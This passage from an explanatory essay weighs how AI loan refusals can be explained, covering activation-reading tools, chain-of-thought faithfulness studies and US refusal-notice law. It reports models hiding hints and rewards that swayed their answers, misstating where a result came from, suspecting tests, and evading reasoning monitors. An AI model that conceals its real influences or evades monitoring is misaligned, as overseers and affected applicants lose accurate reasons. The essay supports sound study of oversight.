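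With the stronger language models, the agent usually proposed sensible hypotheses. It went wrong more often when testing them, because its plans were incomplete, its code failed or it left the question unresolved. With GPT-5.4, for example, only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Better coding models should reduce some of these failures, but better coding alone won't determine what counts as a good test.

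### The work that people still do

In all of these studies, software wrote the explanations. This table lists what people did.

| Study | Before the software ran | Afterwards, or to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Chose the models and layers, and wrote instructions for the first summaries | Graded 186 descriptions and 22 audit reports by hand, and confirmed findings by other means |
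| Haklay and colleagues | Chose the tasks and supplied the list of components | Investigated disagreements with the published answers, and tested for memory |
| Khan and colleagues | Wrote reference answers for 163 components | Rated a sample of 68 component descriptions, two people to each |
| Bazzani and Mossing | Designed tests with answers they could establish | Compared versions and worked out why some tests got worse |

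Much of this labour doesn't grow with the number of explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues graded the 186 descriptions to check an automatic grader, which was meant to detect signs that Claude suspected researchers were testing it. They normally took descriptions at 50 points in each conversation, so 186 is fewer than they would take from four conversations. The grader's verdicts matched theirs 97% of the time, and they could then use it on conversations from 16 evaluations. For the audit reports, they adjusted the grader's instructions until its verdicts matched their own on the 22 they had read, then had software grade the rest.

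The 97% agreement shows only that the grader interprets the descriptions as the researchers do. Both could agree that a description mentions a test even if the model suspected nothing. The researchers therefore made prompts more realistic, changed the model's activations directly, and compared tests with ordinary use. Signs of suspicion generally rose and fell as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that merely responded to artificial-looking prompts would have behaved the same way. Someone would have to devise another experiment to decide between these explanations.

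People no longer have to write most of the explanation, but they still have to help judge whether it is true, which is harder. A loan officer can write a refusal letter, but very few could test whether a description of an activation is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present their tool as a source of hypotheses to confirm by other methods. Šekrst and Geld object that such confirmation works best where it matters least. Researchers could find the faulty data behind the Russian replies, but if a model is hiding an aim, nobody has a list of its aims to compare with the description.

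Barez and colleagues want people to set the standards, review a random sample of the automated explanations (for example, 5%), and investigate any that fail automatic checks. If the lender reviewed 5% of 100,000 refusals and spent an hour on each, the reviews would take 5,000 hours a year, compared with 25,000 hours for officers to spend 15 minutes on every refusal. But an hour probably isn't enough to run the kind of experiment that confirmed the Texas label.

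Software has therefore taken over one of the three jobs said to need people, supplying terms that a person can understand. It also does part of the second, choosing the question, since an autoencoder can find something that nobody asked about. It is least reliable at the third, checking that the answer is true of the model.

### Explaining one refusal

The applicant wants a reason for the refusal, not a description of the network, and perhaps wants to know whether a longer credit history would have changed the decision.

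The descriptions seem to help little with that second question. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent reads a conversation and predicts whether a particular change to it would alter the model's behaviour. Some agents can also use a natural language autoencoder or another tool that reads activations. Bazzani and Mossing report that none of the tools tested, including autoencoders, improved on predictions made from the conversation alone. This doesn't contradict the audit result, because finding an aim that runs through all of a model's behaviour is a different task from predicting the effect of one edit.

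Bazzani and Mossing met the same difficulty. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a mark beside a wrong answer, then tried to tell from descriptions of its activations whether the mark had caused its mistake. Results stopped improving after the early rounds of training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) similarly finds that rebuilding activations more accurately doesn't necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour more accurately.

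The lender can answer the applicant more simply by running the language model several times on an application with a longer credit history, which doesn't require interpreting activations.

Describing every activation would also produce far too much to read. Language models process text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and an autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each token it describes. An application of 1,000 tokens would get a description of about 500,000. Bazzani and Mossing shorten the description by averaging the activations over longer stretches of text. In their tests, averaging over long stretches hid a secret word that showed up mainly at one point, but made it easier to notice that a model had invented a fact, because the signs were spread over a whole passage. Someone has to choose the length of the stretches, and the best length depends on what they are looking for.

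Even a true description may be about the application instead of the decision. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested whether another model could recover the original text from the activations. If it can, a verbaliser could reread the text and guess the rest. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found such shortcuts severe and common. A description that correctly mentions the applicant's low income might therefore show only that the low income was in the application. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* looked for a model's unwritten reasoning as it solved maths problems, and concluded that the descriptions reveal it "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

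In lending, these descriptions are best used to find facts that nobody has thought to test for. Bazzani and Mossing studied a small language model that was bad at identifying an essay writer's native language when asked directly. It did better when it was given descriptions of its own activations, so the activations evidently held clues that were missing from its direct answers. A lender's network might pick up the same clues from a covering letter. Finding them there wouldn't prove that the network used them, because networks also carry information that doesn't affect the result.

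But the lender would know what to test. It could rewrite the applicant's letter as a native speaker might, keep the income and credit history the same, and run the model again. If the refusal turned into an acceptance, the applicant would have strong grounds for a complaint, and the lender would have to find out how many other people it had refused for the same reason.

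## Asking a language model for its own reasons

A lender that uses a language model can get a reason for every refusal without an officer writing anything. After the model outputs "refuse" for our applicant, a program prompts it for a reason, and within seconds it generates a paragraph about a low income and a short credit history.

The quality of the paragraph is no evidence that it is true. A language model writes one token at a time and calculates each one from all the text so far. When it starts on the reason, that text already contains the application, the word "refuse" and the question "why?", and the model continues with whatever its training has made likely. Another language model that had no part in the decision could write much the same paragraph from the same text. If a clerk changed "refuse" to "accept" before asking, the model would probably argue fluently for accepting, much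 as people defended photographs they had not chosen.

The model can still use the activations it computed while reading the application, so its explanation could in principle describe what led to the refusal. But ordinary training does little to make it do so.

### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

A reason that the model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. But many models now write out their reasoning first, and those steps can influence the answer. If a step reads "this income won't cover the repayments", the model calculates its answer from that sentence as well as from the application.

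The steps may still have no effect on the answer. *Lie to Me* (Richard Young, 2026) describes a test in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning of Claude models short, added mistakes to it or reworded it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer whatever happens to its steps, the steps are not why it gave that answer. The effect of the changes varied a lot from task to task.

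A lender may not get to see the steps either. *Beyond Training* (2026) uses AI companies' documentation to compare what they offered customers in May 2026. OpenAI supplied summaries of its models' reasoning but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic could return the full reasoning or a model-written summary, but some of its models, including Fable, left the reasoning out by default. A summary is also generated text, so the lender would have to check it too.

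### Planting an influence

To test whether a model reports what influenced it, researchers need cases where they already know the influence. To create these cases, they take a question, add a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, and see whether the answer changes.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models clues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to Young, the clues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran similar tests on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation is no more trustworthy than a short one. When training rewarded models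 for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 newer or comparable models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as an influence if the model switched to the hinted answer. A language model then judged whether the written reasoning openly relied on the hint. One hint only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer, so the results cover the other five, which changed 10,276 answers.

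| Hint | Reasoning relies on it openly (one AI judge) | Reasoning mentions it (keyword search, then three AI judges) |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key hidden in the question's data tags | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automatic grader expects this answer" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
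| "This comes from unauthorised access to the answer key" | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

(The hints are paraphrased.) The two columns differ most for the professor hint. A model can write that a professor favours an answer, work through some chemistry, and then present that answer as if it had reached it independently. A keyword search counts this as a mention of the hint, but a judge looking for the real reason behind the answer may not. Someone has to decide which standard an explanation should meet, and an explanation given to a refused applicant should meet the stricter one.

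These rates are higher than in 2025, but they don't show that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double its earlier score. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Some of the 10,276 changes may also have had nothing to do with what the hint said, because adding any sentence to a question can change a model's answer, and a third of random changes would be to the hinted option.

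The models differed far more than their sizes would explain. This table shows five of the twelve. The last two columns come from a cruder keyword search, first of the reasoning and then of the answer a user would read.

| Model | Reasoning relies on the hint openly | Keywords in the reasoning | Keywords in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
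| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Young thinks the models suppress the hint when they write their answers. That may be too strong, because the instructions asked them to choose an option, not to explain their choice. The result still matters for lending, because a letter to an applicant would normally be based on the model's answer, and the two models with the most open reasoning hardly ever mentioned the hint in their answers.

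Suppose a branch manager adds a note to our applicant's file saying the applicant seemed unreliable. The language model refuses the loan and gives income and credit history as its reasons. The note is the same kind of influence as the professor's opinion, and models fail to acknowledge that kind of influence about half the time on Young's stricter measure.

### Asking for an odd number

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, whose autoencoders turn activations into English, asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always gave an odd number. When they added to its instructions a line of code that awarded a small reward for even numbers, it almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward.

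The descriptions of the model's activations mentioned the reward for even numbers and a suspicion that the request was a test. A reader who saw only the reply might put it down to carelessness. To check whether the reward mattered, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the edit to alter the model's activations, as they had with the rhyme about the rabbit. The model then produced odd numbers more often, and a random change to the activations had less effect. The reward therefore seems to have been a cause of the even numbers.

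The researchers call the behaviour brittle, so it may disappear if the instructions are worded differently. A one-number reply also leaves little room for reasons. In another of their cases, the model had room to explain and still gave the wrong impression. They asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum by running code, and rigged the code tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. It had apparently worked out the answer before using the tool, but a reader would have assumed the number came from the code.

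### Models that no longer need to write things down

Written reasoning is most trustworthy when a model can't do the task without it, and the range of such tasks is shrinking. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

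One of AISI's tests used maths problems that models had to solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the test managed problems of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

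Most loan decisions probably take less working out than a six-minute competition problem. If so, even the older models could have made them without writing out any steps, so lending was a bad case for relying on written reasoning even before Astra.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, examines the causes of these changes. Models that predict text better after their initial training can do more without written steps, and some changes to a network's design have the same effect. Later training by reward and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues expect written reasoning to become less revealing as models improve. As recently as March, OpenAI had published a post called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of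 thought, and that’s good*. According to the passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, by the time Astra came out, OpenAI's own tests had shown that its reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning had.

Neither measure directly shows how informative the reasoning is, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A model that could skip the steps may still write them out accurately. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models' control over their reasoning with how much a second model could learn from reading it. The relationship depended on the kind of control and the test.

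### When written reasoning is informative

Written reasoning still has value. In Young's tests, the reasoning openly relied on the hint in most cases, and for some models a reader who saw only the answers would have missed nearly all of these cases. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than watching its actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls it a new opportunity for oversight, though an imperfect and possibly fragile one.

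However, catching misbehaviour is easier than explaining a refusal. An overseer who reads thousands of records benefits even if the reasoning reveals a problem in only seven cases out of ten. Our applicant gets one letter and cannot tell whether it is one of the three in ten where the reasoning does not reveal the problem.

Even when a model has to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning can also omit why it gave the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between learning which steps a model took and learning why it gave its answer. Suppose a lender's model can't reliably add up an applicant's debts over 36 months without writing out the sums. The written reasoning will include those sums, but it may not show whether the branch manager's note led the model to treat the total as too high, because the model can use the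 note without writing about it.

One way around this problem is to compute the answer from the written steps. Young also describes work by Lyu and colleagues, who had a language model translate a question into a short program, which a computer then ran to get the answer. The program faithfully shows how the answer followed from the translation, because only the program produced it. Young notes that this fails for open-ended questions that no one can turn into a program. But it would suit lending quite well, where the language model could fill in a points card.

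### Training models to describe themselves

If ordinary training doesn't make a model's account of itself accurate, special training might. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried this with several kinds of question, including one much like the hint tests. They ran a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice questions with and without an added line such as "Hint: B", to see whether the hint changed the answer, and to what. They then trained a copy of the model to predict both.

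Before training, Qwen3-8B got both parts right 8.9% of the time. It predicted that the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers changed. After training, it was right 83.4% of the time. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached only 58.1% when trained to make the same predictions about Qwen.

Li and colleagues take the gap between 83.4% and 58.1% as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings, meaning it can use information about itself that an outsider lacks. Their other results suggest that much of the gap comes from how similar the two models are. When they trained models to describe components of Llama-3.1-8B, its close relative Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B, while a much larger Llama model did no better. A model seems able to interpret another model's activations when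 they are similar to its own.

Training also changes the copy, so it is no longer quite the model it describes. Li and colleagues aimed to describe the original and left this problem aside. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a somewhat reassuring experiment, in which models were trained on explanations of their initial behaviour while their actual behaviour was allowed to drift. The models ended up describing their new behaviour better than the old behaviour they had been taught to describe.

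Li and colleagues found the right answers for their training data by removing the hint and running the model again. A lender can do the same with the manager's note to learn whether it changed our applicant's result, and the answer will be right more than 83% of the time. A self-describing model would therefore be useful mainly for quickly searching hundreds of possible influences for the few worth testing. Li and colleagues say that when the stakes are high, people must always validate such descriptions with more rigorous methods.

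Another approach is to improve the written reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. This helped in all three models they tried, whose reasoning had become less revealing, for example because earlier training had taught them to evade a monitor. The method needs no human labels. But reasoning can predict a loan refusal perfectly and still give the wrong grounds for it, so a high score on this measure wouldn't prove to a lender that the reasons were true.

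### What a lender would have to check

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish an indicator for each of five conditions that must hold before anyone can rely on a model's written reasoning to catch harm. Each condition depends on the one before it, so if several indicators look bad, the problem began at the earliest condition that failed. The indicators would help a lender choose a model, but they wouldn't show how that model explains loan decisions.

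For that, the lender would have to plant influences in its own applications. Suppose it adds a manager's doubtful note to 1,000 applications that the model had accepted, and the model now consistently refuses 300 of them. If the stated reasons mention the note in 210 of those cases, the letters to the other 90 applicants would have left out the deciding fact. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released datasets and code for such tests in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, including a way to filter out cases where the change in the answer is mostly noise. Published tests use material like science questions and moral dilemmas, so the lender's staff would still have to write the notes, choose which other influences to plant and decide what counts as mentioning them. They would also have to read a sample of the results, given how far Young's two automatic measures disagreed, and repeat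 the work whenever the supplier updated the model.

This gives a rate for the model as a whole. The lender can also test the reasons in each letter by running the model on altered applications. Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so a program might run each altered application ten times and count the acceptances. With two reasons per letter, 100,000 refusals would take two million runs, which costs money but no staff time.

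That test can only confirm or refute the reasons the model gave. Suppose our applicant would have got the loan with a longer credit history, and would also have got it without the manager's note. The letter about credit history is true and passes the test, but the applicant never learns about the note. A program could have found the note's effect just as easily by deleting the note and running the model again, if someone had thought to include notes in the test.

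## Telling the person affected

American lenders have had to tell applicants why they were refused since the 1970s, and many now have software do it. Refusal notices are therefore the longest-running case of automated explanation, and the best evidence that a lender can explain every decision without a person working on each case.

### What a refusal notice must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people the right to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. The notices giving these reasons are meant to make lending decisions transparent and protect applicants from discrimination, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*. The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties when a lender relied on outside information, such as a credit report.

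The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for Regulation B, which puts the first of these laws into practice. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state its principal reasons or tell the applicant they can ask for them. The reasons must be the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If an applicant passes the model and an officer then turns them down, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed.

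*Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, points out that a lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, because that is too vague. The lender also can't simply pass on the factors that lowered the applicant's credit score, since these explain another company's score rather than the lender's refusal.

A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. In the CFPB's example, a notice may read "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The lender must name a factor even when its connection with repaying loans is unclear, such as the age of the applicant's car, but it doesn't have to justify using that factor.

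### From a score to a standard phrase

A program can turn a score into reasons in four steps:

1. Compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average in a comparison group.
2. Rank the factors by how far the applicant falls short.
3. Look up the standard phrase for each of the top factors.
4. Print up to four phrases, since the CFPB thinks that more are unlikely to help.

The choice of comparison group can change which reason comes first, as it did with Shapley values. The lookup table also takes human judgement, because someone has to decide which phrase describes each input. Staff only have to write the table once and can borrow most of the phrases.

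Officials wrote the best-known list of phrases, which comes from the model notices in Regulation B. The Federal Reserve Board last revised the regulation in *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011), and authority over it passed to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) that July, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* now contains ten sample forms. The refusal forms include a checklist of common reasons and a space for others, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). By writing these forms, a few officials have in effect done part of the setup work for the whole industry.

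Our lender's program would probably tick two of the boxes on the first form, and the applicant would receive something like this:

> We are unable to offer you credit. Our principal reasons are:
>
> - Income insufficient for amount of credit requested
> - Limited credit experience

The notice takes no staff time and mentions both facts the model used. If a clerk dropped a digit from the applicant's income, the mention of income might prompt the applicant to check the figure.

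However, the income reason is inaccurate. Our lender's model checks whether the applicant's income is low, but it doesn't use the amount requested. Someone who believed the notice might apply for a smaller loan, and the lender would refuse them again. The program should leave that box empty and print "low income" in the space for other reasons. Somebody has to notice the mismatch and correct the lookup table, but every later notice will then be right.

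The notice also omits the predicted risk of 70%, the limit of 40%, and the fact that either a higher income or a longer history would have been enough. The second lender, whose model adds up separate effects, would send the same notice, although its applicants can't get a loan by building a longer history alone. Applicants therefore learn little from the notice that would help them plan.

Lenders' refusal notices don't tell applicants what would have changed the decision, because the law doesn't require it and the standard forms have no box for it. A program could easily add the sentence "Either a higher income or a longer credit history would have got you the loan." The notices show that software can give reasons for 100,000 refusals, but those reasons lack detail because the minimum standard was written for short checklists.

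### Complex models and withdrawn guidance

A fixed list of phrases fits a scorecard with ten familiar factors better than a model with hundreds of inputs. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing someone, even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported that the bureau would not accept the excuse that a lender's technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". In effect, lenders can't lawfully refuse people using a model they can't explain.

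In 2023, the CFPB issued a second circular that addressed the problem in our applicant's notice. Lenders could not rely on the sample checklist if its phrases didn't specifically and accurately describe their reasons.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. It explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it wanted guidance only where this reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center notes in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the bureau did not question the content of any of the documents.

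| Source | What it means for our lender | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | It must give specific, accurate principal reasons | In force |
| Official interpretation of Regulation B | It must name the factors it scored, but not how or why they counted | In force |
| 2022 circular on complex algorithms | An opaque model is no excuse | Withdrawn |
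| 2023 circular on sample forms | Ticking the nearest box is not enough | Withdrawn |

A lender that ticks an inaccurate box still breaks the regulation, but the CFPB is less likely to pursue it. Other federal agencies and the states can also enforce consumer law.

There may be newer guidance. Liput (2026) reported in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, a mortgage industry column, that the bureau had issued another circular on complex algorithms in May 2026. But the circular he describes closely matches the withdrawn one from 2022, and it doesn't appear in the CFPB's *Recent updates*, although that page may not list circulars. The report is too doubtful for a lender to rely on.

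The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The campaign group Better Markets objects that the framework ignores the risk of unfair lending when algorithms refuse people without clear reasons, as NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports. The Federal Reserve has also warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending. A refusal notice that gave "rental history" as the reason could be accurate without revealing that the history had acted as a proxy.

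### Do explanations help their readers?

Regulation B doesn't require lenders to check whether anybody understands their notices. Researchers have tested explanations mostly on people who use a model's advice, rather than on people who were turned down based on a model's output.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked a total of 3,800 people, across a series of experiments, to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and some people saw how it weighted those facts while others saw only its prediction. The versions were otherwise equivalent, so any difference in people's behaviour came from the presentation.

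People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely when that would have helped them. When the model made a large mistake, such as overpricing an apartment with an odd combination of rooms, people who could see the weights were worse at spotting and correcting it. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them. These were online participants with little at stake, so trained loan officers might do better, but the experiment gives reason to doubt that being able to read a model makes people good at catching its errors.

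Trained professionals had trouble too. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, one of which diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

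| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 |
| Standard predictions with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations should have exposed the biased models, but they recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, a gain that could be due to chance. Highlighted X-rays may be a poor way to reveal this kind of bias. A sentence saying that the diagnosis would change if the patient were 70 might have worked better, but the study didn't test one.

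Pooled results are no more encouraging. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of people working with AI also found that adding explanations made no significant difference. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explanation and trust. Given the clinicians' results, more trust is not always a benefit, because people who trust a biased model more are not better off.

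### Explanations that software prefers

Explanations can also teach people a skill, which makes the explanations easier to test because researchers can measure whether people perform better afterwards. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people how to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose the test that divides the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four scores 1, a two and six split scores 0.81, and a one and seven split scores 0.54.

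A learning program worked out the strategy from example circuits and expressed it as code. Language models then translated the code into English, and three other runs of language models graded the results for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The graders rated these explanations higher than templates that people had written for earlier studies, even though those templates had helped people learn.

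The researchers then divided 144 people into three groups. Forty learned from examples alone, 62 also read the generated explanations, and 42 read short explanations written by experts. Everyone then solved 15 problems. Some were about circuits, and others were about blocked water pipes or finding a number in an ordered list, which can be solved with the same strategy. Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference on any type of problem.

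The exception was a subgroup of 56 people who had done well on their first problem. Among them, those who read the experts' explanations did much better on circuits than the other two groups, while the generated explanations gave no advantage over examples alone. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it splits an already small sample, so it needs repeating. They suggest that the experts' texts worked because they stuck to the central rule, while the generated ones were longer and more elaborate. The generated texts also came from models well behind today's.

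The graders' mistake matters more for lenders than the subgroup result. A lender might well use one language model to write its letters and another to approve them, and both could favour thorough, well-organised paragraphs that don't help applicants understand the decision. Ai and colleagues also had experts check the highest-scoring quarter of the explanations before showing any to participants. This check showed that, for one task, several high-scoring explanations made the critical error of ignoring how the circuit was connected.

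Our lender could run its own experiment by sending the standard notice to one group of volunteers and a fuller letter to another, then asking both whether a longer credit history would have been enough for approval. The experiment needs human readers, but not for every refusal. A few hundred volunteers could reveal a fault that would otherwise affect every applicant.

### Turning attributions into prose

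*LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) surveys ways of using language models to turn the results of methods such as SHAP into ordinary prose. The language model only has to put the result into words, because another model has made the decision and a separate method has calculated what mattered. This is different from asking a language model why it made its own decision.

It can do this in any language, at any length and for any level of knowledge. That is an improvement on "limited credit experience", especially for a model as large as HART. But Bilal and colleagues say these narratives are meant partly to foster trust, and also warn that a model can present incorrect outputs convincingly.

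Suppose our lender gives a language model the Shapley values, 35 points for income and 25 for history, and asks for a friendly explanation. It might produce this:

> Your income would leave little room for repayments, and because you have only recently started borrowing, we could not see how you manage debt.

Neither claim comes from the numbers, though both sound reasonable. The lender's model has no information about the applicant's spending, so its output can't reflect how much room there was for repayments. It learned only that people with low incomes and short histories had often defaulted. The language model added the kind of reason that lenders usually give, and an applicant with low living costs might waste time arguing against it.

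A program can catch some of these errors by checking that the prose mentions the right facts, in the right order and with the right figures. Invented connections between the facts are harder to detect because they can take any form. The lender could prevent them by restricting the language model to sentences that staff have approved, but the result would be a longer version of the checklist. A fixed letter is better for our lender's two inputs, though a language model may be worth the extra checking when there are hundreds.

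### Answering follow-up questions

Esposito views explanation as communication, which makes the conversation after the letter as important as the letter itself. The applicant will most likely ask whether a longer credit history would have been enough. A language model that has only the Shapley values may subtract the points attributed to credit history from the predicted risk and wrongly answer no, as a human reader might.

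The remedy is to let the language model run the lender's model instead of reasoning about it. *Explaining machine learning models with interactive natural language conversations using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system. A language model translates the user's question into a command, a program runs the command on the model that made the prediction, and the system builds its reply from the result. The language model can still mistranslate the question, but the answer comes from running the model. In a test on a disease prediction task, 73% of the healthcare workers agreed that they would use the system over a point-and-click alternative. That figure mainly reflects whether they liked the system, not whether it helped them understand the model.

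This would work well for questions about what the lender's model does. If the applicant asks why the limit is 40%, software can quote the lender's policy, but only if someone has written down the reasons for the limit. If the applicant asks for an exception, the software can't grant one unless the lender has authorized it to.

### When the applicant objects

Who has to respond to an objection depends on what the applicant disputes.

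| The applicant's objection | Who has to answer | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| "You have the wrong income" | The lender | Compare the file with a payslip and run the model again |
| "My credit report is wrong" | The company that supplied the report | Find the disputed record and ask its source to confirm it |
| "My circumstances are unusual" | Someone with the power to overrule the model | Gather the file and the model's reasons |
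| "The rule is unfair" | The lender's managers, then perhaps a regulator or court | Compare refusal rates between groups |

The lender may not know that a credit report is wrong, and the company that supplied the report didn't make the decision. Federal law therefore requires the lender to name that company, and the applicant can request a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute it, as Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice* explains. These rights depend on where the information came from. For example, when a lender refuses someone because of their rental history, that person's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record, according to PYMNTS. In 2025, the CFPB also withdrew several guidance documents on the duty to investigate disputed information, according to WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, but the duty itself comes from the law.

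Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), from 1 January 2027 an organisation that uses software to materially influence a decision about someone's loan, job or housing must describe the software's role in plain language within 30 days of an unfavourable result. The person can ask for the data, correct factual errors, and request "meaningful human review" and reconsideration. Crosman reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the state has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection.

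*Colorado's New AI Law* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Venable, describes the limits of these rights. People can correct facts but not predictions or scores, so our applicant could dispute the income on file but not the 70%. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the software, and must consider the relevant evidence rather than simply defer to the output. This rules out token review, which European courts have also rejected. But organisations have to offer a review only where it is "commercially reasonable", a phrase the law itself doesn't define. Some organisations are exempt if they comply with other laws, and individuals get no new right to sue.

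An applicant who thinks the rule itself is unfair has a harder task. Suppose a recent immigrant argues that counting a short credit history against people puts immigrants at a disadvantage. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise liability for disparate impact, according to Bradley's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026). The applicant could still complain if the lender had deliberately treated them worse because of their national origin, but they would need evidence about how it treats other people, which their own notice doesn't contain.

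Software could produce that evidence in seconds by comparing refusal rates. A manager, regulator or judge would still have to decide whether a short history predicts well enough to justify the difference, and the manager would have to be willing to change the model.

Answering objections is case-by-case work, but only for the people who object. If one in fifty of our lender's 100,000 refused applicants objected, and each objection took an hour, staff would spend 2,000 hours a year on them. That is less than a tenth of the time it would take to explain every refusal by hand. The lender could reduce those hours further by sending uninformative notices, because few applicants could then tell whether they had anything to object to.
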